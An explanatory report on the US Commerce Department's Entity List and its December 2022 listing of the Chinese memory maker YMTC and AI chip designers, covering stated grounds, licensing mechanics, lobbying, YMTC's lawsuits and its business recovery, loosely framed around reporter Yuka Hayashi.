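# Yuka Hayashi's reporting on the Entity List and Chinese chipmakers such as YMTC

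## Who is Yuka Hayashi, and what is the Entity List?

Yuka Hayashi is a former Wall Street Journal reporter who covered American trade and economic security policy from Washington, including export controls, which are US government limits on what companies may sell abroad. One of these controls is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled items without a licence. In December 2022 the department added Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory chips, and 35 other firms to the list. Many of those firms design chips for artificial intelligence.

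Hayashi comes from Tokyo, where she studied economics at Waseda University before taking a master's degree in journalism at Columbia. She started at Reuters and also worked for Dow Jones in New York and Tokyo. She then spent two decades at the Journal, according to *Yuka Hayashi*, a staff profile from The Asia Group, the consultancy where she now works. From 2004 to 2015 she was a correspondent in Tokyo, writing about Japan's economy and society and the geopolitics of East Asia, including a year covering the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident. From Washington she covered trade and economic security under the Trump and Biden administrations. The Hinrich Foundation's *Yuka Hayashi*, a shorter biography from a foundation that works on trade, adds the Obama administration. The two accounts are compatible, since Obama was in office until January 2017 and the foundation describes her subject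 more loosely, as economic and trade policy.

She is now a vice president in The Asia Group's Japan practice, where she oversees research and analysis across the Washington and Tokyo offices. She is also a senior fellow at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, where she works on international trade, economic security and US relations with East Asia.

It is harder to establish which Entity List stories Hayashi wrote. Her byline has not been confirmed on any story about the December 2022 additions or any other round of listings, though she may have written some.

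Another reporter's account of the same decision illustrates this kind of news story. Alper (2022), in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, reported for Reuters that the administration had added YMTC and 21 "major" Chinese companies in AI chips to a trade blacklist. Alper gave the government's reason, a fear that YMTC could divert American technology to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on the list. The story said that officials had set out the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, and that YMTC's suppliers would need a licence that is difficult to get. Stories like this usually also include replies from the companies and from Beijing. A reporter who writes that officials feared diversion is confirming that officials gave this reason, but takes no position on whether the fear was justified. Selection and wording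 do involve some judgement ("blacklist" is newsroom shorthand, not the legal term), but far less than a signed opinion piece does.

Hayashi may have published her own opinions on export controls since leaving the paper, but this is also unconfirmed. Readers could easily mistake two publications from her current employers for her work. Hannah Feldshuh prepared The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a client memo. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Understanding the Chip Export Controls* (2023) argues that Washington should deny China the most advanced chip technology while its allies share the work of developing the next generations. It has no named author, so this argument is attributable to the institute.

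### The Entity List

The Commerce Department first published the Entity List in 1997 to tell the public which foreign parties were involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction. An exporter of pumps or machine tools is unlikely to discover that an overseas trading company buys for a missile programme, but a government with intelligence services sometimes can. The department later widened the grounds for listing, first to activities subject to State Department sanctions and then to any activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

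For its first ten years the list had only about 200 companies, mostly in aerospace, chemicals and logistics. The government began to use it more often in 2008, and it grew to about 700 entries by early 2017 and almost 1,400 by late 2020. The best-known addition of those years was the telecoms company Huawei, in May 2019. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, describes the efforts of that period as scattershot. The stated case against Huawei was mainly that it had evaded sanctions on Iran, while the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC was added in December 2020 for supporting China's military modernisation. The government has also used the list for very different purposes, such as when it added the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in November 2021.

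Chinese companies have come to dominate the additions. In December 2024 alone, the government added 140 Chinese companies to the list, most of them in chipmaking equipment, according to Feldshuh's memorandum. The Wire China, a news magazine, put the total added from Donald Trump's first inauguration to September 2025 at almost 1,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, publishes the Entity List as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These are the US rules on exports of commercial and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Federal Register's *Entity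 List Additions* (2023) explains that the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry. A listed company may petition the committee in writing for removal, but a single member's vote can keep it on the list.

BIS can list a company without first warning it or inviting public comment. It announced YMTC's listing on 15 December 2022, put it into effect on the 16th and published it in the Federal Register on the 19th. A committee vote to add a company does not guarantee that it will be listed. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that an interagency committee had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies. The administration then held back more than 100 names while it tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A company's absence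 from the list is therefore weak evidence that officials think it harmless.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal From the Unverified List* (2022) added YMTC to the list under section 744.11 of the EAR, which contains the legal test. The committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts it can state, that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The risk criterion allows the government to list a company for what it might do, and the committee does not have to show that the company broke any law. The section gives examples of conduct that can meet the test, such as supporting terrorism, obstructing an American inspection, or behaving in a way that creates a risk of violating the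 EAR, but the committee may also act on other grounds.

Suppliers are responsible for complying with a listing. If an American company that sells cleaning equipment for chip factories finds that a customer has just joined the list, it must first check the entry, which specifies the items that need a licence. For the December 2022 additions, BIS chose the widest scope, "all items subject to the EAR". That phrase covers nearly everything commercial that is in the United States or comes from there, including ordinary goods that could otherwise go to China without a licence. The supplier must then apply to BIS and wait for a decision, and it generally cannot use the licence exceptions available in other cases. BIS judges the application by the review policy stated in the entry, often a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve.

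The licence requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the deal, whether as buyer, intermediary, recipient or final user, so a supplier cannot avoid it by invoicing another company. It also covers re-exports. A distributor in Singapore needs a licence to send an American-made part to a listed company in Wuhan, just as a seller in California would. Some goods made entirely abroad also fall under the EAR if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. For the AI chip designers listed in December 2022, BIS added a "footnote 4" designation, which applies an especially strict version of this foreign direct product rule.

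A listing has traditionally covered only the legal entities it names, which is why the October 2023 notice listed the chip designer Biren separately in Beijing, Guangzhou and Hangzhou, and its competitor Moore Threads separately in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a newly registered business. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed parties. As The Wire China noted, this multiplied the number of restricted Chinese companies several times over. BIS suspended the rule that November after negotiations with China, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

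The Entity List's controls govern what goes to a listed company, so an American business may still buy from one. A listed company may also still receive goods that are not subject to the EAR, and the list does not freeze its assets. A listing is less severe than an order naming a "denied person", which prohibits almost any dealing with that person in goods subject to the EAR. Other laws can add restrictions, such as a defence act passed in the same month as the YMTC listing, which barred federal agencies from buying the company's chips.

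### The Unverified List and YMTC

BIS also keeps a less restrictive list, the Unverified List, for companies whose use of American goods it has been unable to check. Unlike a place on the Entity List, an unverified listing is not a judgement about a company's conduct or the risk it poses. BIS usually relies on an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as promised. A supplier may still sell to an unverified company, but it cannot use licence exceptions, and before shipping goods that need no licence it must obtain a signed statement in which the customer promises to comply with the EAR and cooperate with checks.

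In October 2022 BIS linked the Unverified List to the Entity List. On October 7 it placed 31 Chinese parties, including YMTC, on the Unverified List. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) describes the accompanying plan to step up restrictions on companies that failed to undergo checks, even when their own government's policy was the obstacle. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company onto the Unverified List, and after another 60 days without a check, it would begin moving the company onto the Entity List. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted that BIS also amended the grounds for listing so that continued interference by a host country could count against a company. This gave Chinese companies a reason to press Beijing to allow checks, but it also meant they could be penalized for a refusal they had no power to reverse.

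*Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the December additions, also reported that 25 parties were coming off the Unverified List after successful checks.

YMTC went the other way, moving from the Unverified List to the Entity List in ten weeks, but not because of a blocked inspection. In its December rule, BIS removed one entity, evidently YMTC, from the Unverified List and said that its reasons for adding the company to the Entity List had nothing to do with preventing an end-use check. BIS removed it only because its policy is not to keep a company on both lists at once. News accounts are less exact on this point. Wang's report for the South China Morning Post, *US adds 36 Chinese companies to export blacklist*, counted two YMTC companies on the Unverified List.

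YMTC, founded in Wuhan in 2016 with heavy state investment, makes NAND flash, the memory chips that keep data without power in phones and solid-state drives. According to Wang, it had 5 to 6 per cent of the NAND market when the United States listed it. Processors can work only on data that memory and storage supply, so every computer, from a phone to an AI data centre, depends on such chips.

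## What reasons did the US government give for listing YMTC and other chip and AI firms?

The US government listed YMTC because it saw a significant risk that the company would divert goods to Huawei and Hikvision. It listed the AI chip firms because it said they had already acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation.

Both reasons appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), the December 2022 rule. BIS gave six grounds for the 36 additions:

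| Stated ground | Number | Who | Footnote 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring US goods for military modernisation, as AI chip entities with close ties to bodies that support the military | 21 | Ten Cambricon companies and 11 others | Yes |
| Acquiring US goods for military modernisation | 2 | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and a Shanghai chip research centre | No |
| Acquiring US goods for military modernisation, with ties to weapons work | 7 | An aircraft-materials institute and six others | No |
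| Risk of diversion to listed parties | 4 | YMTC, its Japanese unit, Hefei Core Storage and PXW | No |
| Surveillance and repression in Xinjiang, and procurement for Iran's Revolutionary Guard | 1 | Tiandy | No |
| Illegal exports to Iran for drones and missiles | 1 | UniStrong | No |

All 36 entries carry the widest licence requirement and the same review policy, a presumption of denial.

### The AI chip firms and other military listings

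The 21 AI chip entities make up far fewer than 21 separate businesses. Ten are parts of Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI processors. Seven more share names with CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, or with its 28th Research Institute and its LES subsidiary. The remaining four include the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

BIS justified listing all 21 in a single paragraph, saying that they "are, or have close ties to, government organizations that support the Chinese military". For some of them, the tie is clear. The address BIS gave for one laboratory is a building at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. BIS did not say which organisation it meant for Cambricon, but it may have meant the Institute of Computing Technology, where the company's founders came from. It also did not identify the American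 goods that any of the 21 had acquired.

BIS explained some of the nine other military listings in more detail than others. SMEE is China's leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. BIS accused SMEE and the research centre of seeking American goods for military modernisation, without giving details. It linked the other seven to hypersonic weapons, software for modelling weapons damage, and radomes (the covers that protect a missile's radar) for ballistic missiles, but did not say which did which work.

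BIS was more specific about UniStrong and Tiandy. It accused UniStrong of helping to export a named category of American electronics to Iran for use in military drones and missile systems. It said Tiandy, a surveillance company, was implicated in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang and had helped Iran's Revolutionary Guard obtain American goods.

### The case against YMTC

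BIS said it had information indicating that YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage posed a risk of diversion to parties on the Entity List, including Huawei and Hikvision. The agencies on the End-User Review Committee concluded that reviewing exports to the three companies in advance would help BIS prevent violations. The rule contains no finding that YMTC had diverted anything or supported the Chinese military.

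BIS gave a similar reason for listing PXW, a chip manufacturer in Shenzhen, but did not name the listed party that might receive the goods. It also said that PXW's "conduct" raised enough concern to justify reviewing its purchases. The paragraph on YMTC does not include this statement, though that may only reflect how officials drafted it.

The listing rule does not specify which goods officials feared YMTC would divert. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release referred to the diversion of "items produced by these entities", which in YMTC's case would mean memory chips. If YMTC made those chips in Wuhan on American machines, selling them to Huawei without a US licence could break American law, because since 2020 a separate foreign direct product rule has covered many goods that foreign factories make for Huawei with US technology. The wording of the listing rule could also cover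 YMTC buying American equipment or parts and passing them on.

BIS did not publicly identify any shipment, date, product or customer order to support its claim about YMTC. The committee must have specific facts but need not disclose them, and some may be classified. News reports in 2022 described a Commerce Department investigation into whether YMTC had already sold chips to Huawei in breach of export controls. BIS did not mention that investigation or its findings in the rule. The public documents show that officials judged the risk to be significant, but outsiders cannot use them to check that judgement.

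### How footnote 4 works

Footnote 4 matters most to companies like Cambricon, which design chips and pay outside factories, called foundries, to make them, often abroad.

Suppose that Cambricon orders a processor from a foundry in Taiwan that uses American equipment. The foundry would have to work through four steps:

1. **Origin.** The foundry makes the chip in Taiwan, and the chip has no significant American content. Without a special rule, it would not be subject to the EAR.
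2. **Production.** The foundry checks how it makes the chip. The footnote 4 rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if major equipment in the factory is. American chipmaking machines will usually meet this test.
3. **Customer.** The foundry checks whether it knows that a footnote 4 company is involved, for example as the buyer or final user. Cambricon has the designation, so the chip is now subject to the EAR.
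4. **Licence.** Cambricon's entry requires a licence for all such items. The foundry must apply to BIS, which will presumptively refuse.

If YMTC orders the same chip from the same foundry, the first two steps have the same result, but the third differs because YMTC has no footnote 4 designation. Its listing therefore does not require the foundry to get a licence. That would change if the foundry knew the chip was for Cambricon, or if another rule covered the chip, such as the controls on advanced chips that apply to all of China. If the chip were subject to the EAR for another reason, such as being shipped from a warehouse in California, YMTC's supplier would need a licence and would face the same presumption of denial.

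BIS described the effect on foundries in similar terms in October 2023, when it gave the designation to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS said foundries would need a licence before sending chips to those entities.

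YMTC has its own factories, so it depends more on machinery suppliers than on foundries. An ordinary listing already covers American machines. Footnote 4 would have extended the controls to many Japanese and Dutch machines made with American technology, but BIS chose not to apply it.

### How YMTC came to be listed

Members of Congress began writing to the administration about YMTC in 2021, but BIS took no formal step until it put the company on the Unverified List in October 2022.

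When BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List ten weeks later, it ruled out incomplete checks as the reason, both for YMTC and for SMEE, the other Chinese company it moved from the Unverified List that day. The timing had suggested that YMTC missed an inspection deadline. *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that the December rules came roughly 60 days after the new policy. BIS did add nine Russian parties to the Entity List in December because it had been unable to complete checks on them.

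BIS removed 25 Chinese parties from its restricted lists that day, after they had passed checks with the Chinese government's cooperation. Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of export enforcement, presented the removals as evidence that the new policy was working.

A successful check might not have helped YMTC in the same way. An inspector can confirm that a machine is in the factory the buyer named, but not whether the factory will later sell its chips to Huawei. BIS did not say whether it had inspected YMTC.

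### Micron's lobbying

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, had lobbied for export controls. Micron competes directly with YMTC and stood to gain from limits on Chinese memory-chip makers, which raises the question of whether the diversion concern was the real reason for listing YMTC.

Lobbying may help explain why officials looked at a particular company. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, submissions from the private sector, including think tanks, had prompted a growing number of listings. The government checked these allegations against its own information, including classified intelligence, before acting. A competitor could therefore have supplied a lead about YMTC and Huawei, but no public document shows that Micron did so.

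Even if it did, the allegation could still be true. Competitors have a motive to exaggerate, but they also know the market and notice who is selling to whom. Showing that the stated reason was a pretext would require evidence about the decision itself, such as committee records showing that the agencies had little basis for the diversion claim, and those records are not public. Micron's lobbying is a good reason to want to see the agencies' evidence, but it does not show that their evidence was weak.

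Some politicians have openly linked commercial harm to export controls. After China restricted the use of Micron's products in 2023, two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, wrote to the commerce secretary. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, their letter suggested responding with an anti-boycott law and "aggressive export controls" against companies such as CXMT, another Chinese maker of memory chips. The letter reflects two lawmakers' views months after YMTC's listing, so it is weak evidence of why the agencies had voted for that listing. Such pressure has not always succeeded either. Reuters reported that the Trump administration later held back the listing of CXMT.

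Other companies have interests that conflict with Micron's. 9to5Mac, a technology news site, cited a 2026 Journal report that Micron was pressing the Trump administration to stop Apple from using memory chips from Chinese suppliers. Apple had been seeking clearance to buy from CXMT and was reportedly negotiating with YMTC. American chip equipment makers have also lobbied, and TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that export controls had affected sales at Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA.

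### The reasons given in later rounds

BIS also gave military reasons for later listings. In March 2023 it listed Inspur, a major Chinese server maker, for acquiring and attempting to acquire American goods in support of military modernisation. In April 2024 it added four firms that officials accused of helping the Chinese military obtain AI chips, a more specific claim than the one against Cambricon. In March 2025 it added 80 entities, including Inspur subsidiaries that it linked to the development of supercomputers for military use.

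The reason given for YMTC concerned where particular goods might end up, whereas some later listings were based more on the technology a company was developing. The October 2023 additions concerned firms working on advanced computing chips. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published 140 additions, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, together with new rules on chips and equipment. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treated the rules and listings as one package. The additions were thus part of a wider effort to slow China's production of advanced chips.

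In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, saying its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 16 entities connected with the chip designer Sophgo the same month. BIS said these entities contributed to advanced chips that furthered Chinese weapons and surveillance, supplied public security agencies, and posed a risk of diversion to Huawei. It based their footnote 4 designation on the first of these reasons.

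The risk of diversion to Huawei was also part of the case against YMTC, but there was more public evidence about Sophgo. News reports in October 2024 said the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip matching one TSMC had made for it turned up in a Huawei AI processor. BIS did not cite this episode in its rule.

In September 2025 BIS also listed companies for diversion that it said had already happened. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor had acquired American chipmaking equipment for two units of SMIC, the listed Chinese chip manufacturer, without the required licence. BIS identified the goods and the recipients in more detail than it had for YMTC. In the same rule it listed four NetForward microelectronics companies because they posed a risk of diversion,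 without mentioning a past transaction. It also added companies in the Fudan Microelectronics group for supplying China's military and security services, and gave a footnote 4 designation to two companies involved in making high-performance chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed a further 26 entities in a notice published on October 9, 2025. The administration then held off on listing other Chinese entities during its negotiations with Beijing. AI chips were again the concern in November 2026. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported for Fox Business that the government had listed Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a small news site's article that quotes the rule, identified the other six as companies in Singapore,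 Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

BIS based these listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods. It did not say that any chips had reached an unauthorised user. The legal ground was therefore close to the one for YMTC four years earlier, but the government disclosed more about its investigation of Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement a week before the listing that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. They said Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the following month its agents did an end-use check with Singaporean police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

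## How did the listed companies and the Chinese government respond?

Most of the companies listed in December 2022 said little at first, while the Chinese government condemned the decision. YMTC later asked BIS to remove it from the list, went to court, and replaced about half its equipment with Chinese machines. By 2026 it was the world's third-largest supplier of NAND flash by volume.

YMTC, Cambricon, CETC, PXW, SMEE and Tiandy did not immediately respond to Alper for the Reuters story on the listings. Cambricon's shares opened 6 per cent lower in Shanghai the next day. Cao's *Tech war*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that a Cambricon executive had told investors the company was still reading the documents and assessing the impact. The companies' failure to respond to Reuters is not evidence that the accusations were true, since a newly listed company has good reason to be careful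 about statements that may matter in a later petition for removal.

Zhipu AI was quicker to object when BIS listed it in January 2025. It said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, because it had itself mastered the core technology of large models.

### Beijing's response

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the December 2022 listings "blatant economic coercion and bullying in the field of technology", according to Alper. Fortune (2024) reported that China's commerce ministry also complained of economic coercion after the December 2024 listings and promised to protect the country's interests. The next day the ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment.

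China had also filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization on 12 December 2022, three days before BIS announced the listings. The complaint was about the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that BIS had issued in October, not about YMTC. The US government replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security.

Even as it protested, Beijing was allowing the inspections that got other Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

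The Chinese government had more success restricting minerals than protesting. In October 2025, shortly after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, China announced broad controls on rare earths, and the two governments suspended both measures the following month. The talks also covered tariffs and other disputes, so the mineral controls may not have been the only reason Washington suspended its rule.

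### YMTC's case against the Commerce Department

YMTC first tried to find out what evidence the government had. In September 2023 its law firm, Husch Blackwell, asked BIS for the proposals that had led the End-User Review Committee to list the company and its Japanese subsidiary. A year later Husch Blackwell sued under the Freedom of Information Act, filing a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024).

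BIS found 553 pages of Entity List documents and at first withheld all of them. According to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025), it later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, then another seven. In October 2025 Judge John Bates ruled that BIS had not justified withholding the rest. BIS had told the court that the information was top secret and that releasing it would gravely damage national security, but had not explained why. Bates did not order BIS to release the documents, and he declined to inspect them himself at that stage.

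YMTC gave a fuller defence in a second lawsuit over records, filed in September 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025) reports that the company had reviewed its business records and found no diversion or violations of the EAR. YMTC said that calling it a diversion risk had no factual or legal basis. It had applied for removal from the Entity List in 2024, given sales records and technical information to BIS, and in May 2025 sent a paper describing further safeguards it would accept.

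YMTC blamed its listing on inaccurate or misleading information that came directly or indirectly from competitors. It inferred this without having seen the proposals, which it was suing to get. It also questioned whether the End-User Review Committee (ERC) had held a proper vote, because the listing rule attributed the decision to "the agencies represented on the ERC" instead of the committee itself, as was usual. This is weak evidence that no proper vote took place, since the wording could be a drafting choice.

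A clean record would not resolve the dispute, because BIS had listed YMTC as a future risk. But YMTC can hardly rebut that prediction without knowing its basis.

On 5 December 2025 YMTC sued the Commerce Department over its placement on the Entity List. Scarcella reported for Reuters that the company argued it had a robust compliance programme and that Commerce had never accused it of violating export law. The suit faces a serious obstacle because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary court review that applies to most federal agencies' decisions. YMTC therefore has to rely on narrower arguments, such as that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Miller & Chevalier, a Washington law firm, recorded no removals from the Entity List in the first half of 2026, so YMTC remained on it.

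In June 2025, YMTC also sued Micron and DCI Group, a public-affairs firm, alleging that Micron had paid for a website that falsely claimed YMTC's chips contained spyware. Micron and DCI denied wrongdoing. Judge Carl Nichols dismissed the case in August 2026 because the disputed statements were political speech, which false-advertising law does not cover. He did not have to decide whether they were true. Because the suit concerned spyware claims, it also provides little evidence about whether YMTC was likely to supply Huawei.

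The listing has hurt YMTC in another dispute with Micron, over patents. The US patent office had agreed to consider YMTC's challenges to two Micron patents, but its director then asked why they should proceed when the Commerce Department had blacklisted the company. In January 2026 he rejected the challenges because YMTC had not clearly explained whether the Chinese government controlled it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Chief Rejects Chinese Firm’s Challenge Over Micron Chips* (2026).

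### The Pentagon's list

YMTC's best-known denial of military ties was a response to the Pentagon's decision to put it on the Chinese Military Companies list in January 2024. That list is separate from the Entity List and restricts military procurement, not exports. YMTC said that it had not supplied its technology for military use and that the Chinese military did not own or control it, two accusations that the Commerce Department's BIS had not made.

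The Pentagon can list a company for much looser connections than ownership. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that a company can qualify through affiliation with certain government bodies or by contributing to the defence industry under China's policy of "military-civil fusion". At first, being listed mainly affected a company's reputation. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has also been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include their products. The second ban has an exception for components, which matters for a memory chip maker.

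The Pentagon's removal of YMTC from its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026 never took effect, although some accounts say the company was removed then and restored in June. According to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026), a new list without YMTC and CXMT appeared on the Federal Register's website on 13 February and disappeared about half an hour later. It reappeared the next morning and was gone by the evening. The Pentagon gave no reason in its withdrawal letter, according to The Standard's *US withdraws newly updated list of firms allegedly aiding Chinas military*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told reporters he hoped that dropping the two memory-chip makers had been an error. Both were on the list that the Pentagon published on 8 June. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching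 the concept of national security" and promised to defend Chinese companies, but WilmerHale noted no specific retaliation in the days that followed.

YMTC sued the Pentagon on the same day it sued the Commerce Department, after trying for more than ten months to engage with defence officials, according to Caixin Global (2025). It said that the Pentagon had used outdated information to link it to China's industry ministry, and that it had lost business with American partners because of the designation. In April 2026 YMTC argued that it designed its products only for civilian use, and in May the Pentagon told the court that it had "substantial" evidence for the designation because the products have military applications, according to Law360's *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026). Both statements could be true, since an army can store data on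 an ordinary commercial chip.

YMTC has a better chance in this case than against Commerce, because courts can review the Pentagon's designations under ordinary administrative law. Courts have usually deferred to the Pentagon, and they dismissed suits by the drone maker DJI and the sensor company Hesai. In August 2026, however, a judge temporarily blocked the designation of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec. He found factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

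### YMTC's business since 2022

The listing looked as though it might cripple YMTC. Wang Lifu, a Shanghai chip analyst whom Cao interviewed in December 2022, expected shortages of machines, materials and components and said normal production would "become difficult". News reports in February 2023 said YMTC had laid off about 10 per cent of its staff, cancelled equipment orders and delayed expanding its factories. YMTC went from a profit of 531 million yuan in 2022 to a loss of 84.2 million yuan in the first nine months of 2023, according to Caixin Global (2025).

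The Chinese state helped pay for YMTC's recovery. Bloomberg reported in March 2023 that the national chip investment fund planned to put $1.9 billion into the company, and the South China Morning Post later put the total from state-backed investors at $7 billion. By November 2023 YMTC was raising billions more. The Financial Times reported that it had used up the earlier money replacing American equipment and developing new components. Yicai Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Chip Giant YMTC Starts Mainland IPO Preparations* describes a further round in 2024, with money from the national fund's second phase and local state investors.

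YMTC spent much of this money on Chinese machines. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the company had replaced around half its equipment with them since the listing and had found ways to stack memory layers using less advanced tools. But in 2024 the research firm TechInsights had found that YMTC still relied on Western suppliers, including ASML and Lam Research.

YMTC's first two production phases can process about 160,000 silicon wafers a month and are running at full capacity, according to Caixin Global (2026). A third, due to start by the end of 2026, is designed to add 100,000 a month. Reuters reported in April that more than half of the third plant's equipment would come from Chinese suppliers, and that the company planned two more plants after it.

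The company's market share has also grown. It was 5 to 6 per cent at the time of the listing. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that YMTC supplied 14 per cent of global shipments in the second quarter of 2026, measured by the amount of memory, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix. Counterpoint ranked it only fifth by revenue, because it sells mostly to makers of consumer products and less to data centres, which pay more.

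YMTC's parent company, CCSH, applied in August 2026 to sell 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion) of shares in Shanghai. The exchange accepted the application for review, which is not final approval (TechNode, *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted*, 2026). Baptista's Reuters report on the prospectus gives a profit of 14.2 billion yuan for 2025 and 33.4 billion yuan for the first three months of 2026.

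Most of that jump came from higher prices. AI data centres had created a worldwide shortage of memory, and YMTC's average selling price in the first quarter was 173 per cent above its 2025 average, or about 2.7 times as high. CCSH's revenue that quarter was 47 billion yuan, about three times its quarterly average for 2025, which implies that it sold only about a tenth more memory. This is a rough estimate because CCSH has some other business, but it suggests that the shortage explains far more of the profit than any recent growth in production.

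### Cambricon and Zhipu AI

Cambricon had a longer slump and then an even sharper recovery. Its revenue was about 700 million yuan a year in 2022 and 2023, and it lost money in both years. In the first half of 2025 it made a profit on revenue of 2.9 billion yuan, more than forty times its revenue in the first half of 2024. Although Cambricon was on the Entity List, it benefited from separate American limits on Nvidia's sales to China, which had removed much of its strongest competition. Beijing was also urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

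Zhipu AI kept releasing competitive models after it was added to the Entity List. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million by going public in Hong Kong and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. This fits its claim that being added to the list would do it little harm. But investors' enthusiasm does not show how much more it had to pay for computing power, or what it might have built with unrestricted access to American hardware.

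### Did the listing slow YMTC down?

Some people have concluded from YMTC's growth that the listing failed, or even helped China become self-reliant. It could plausibly have helped, because a chipmaker that can buy the best American machine has little reason to try a less proven Chinese one. Once it can't buy the American machine, it orders from Chinese toolmakers, who then have the chance to improve their machines in a working factory.

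Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before YMTC was listed in December 2022, and had helped found the company for that purpose. Even without the listing, YMTC would have had to replace American machines, because the October 2022 rules already restricted equipment for making NAND chips with 128 or more layers, which YMTC was producing. American suppliers pulled staff out of its factory that same month.

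Market share is also a poor test of whether the US government achieved its stated aim of keeping goods from reaching Huawei and Hikvision. YMTC's sales could have grown or shrunk whether or not it supplied either company. The listing may even have weakened YMTC's incentive to turn Huawei away. A company that hopes to keep its American suppliers has a strong reason to do so, but YMTC had already lost many of its own.

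The opposite view is that the listing did real damage, which the growth figures hide. The best evidence is the billions spent on replacing equipment, much of which YMTC could otherwise have used to expand. In 2021 it was planning a second plant that would have brought its capacity to 200,000 wafers a month, but five years later it had reached about 160,000. Its technical progress also appears to have slowed. In 2022 it was among the first companies to mass-produce 232-layer chips, but the new generation it began shipping in early 2025 still had 232 working layers.

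Other causes could also explain some of this. YMTC's former parent, Tsinghua Unigroup, had run into severe financial trouble, and news agencies reported in January 2022 that YMTC had dropped one planned factory as a result. The 2023 layoffs came during a global slump in memory prices, when Micron, which was not on any American blacklist, was also cutting about 10 per cent of its workforce. In October 2022, Apple shelved a plan to use YMTC's chips. It was under political pressure, but the listing was still two months away.

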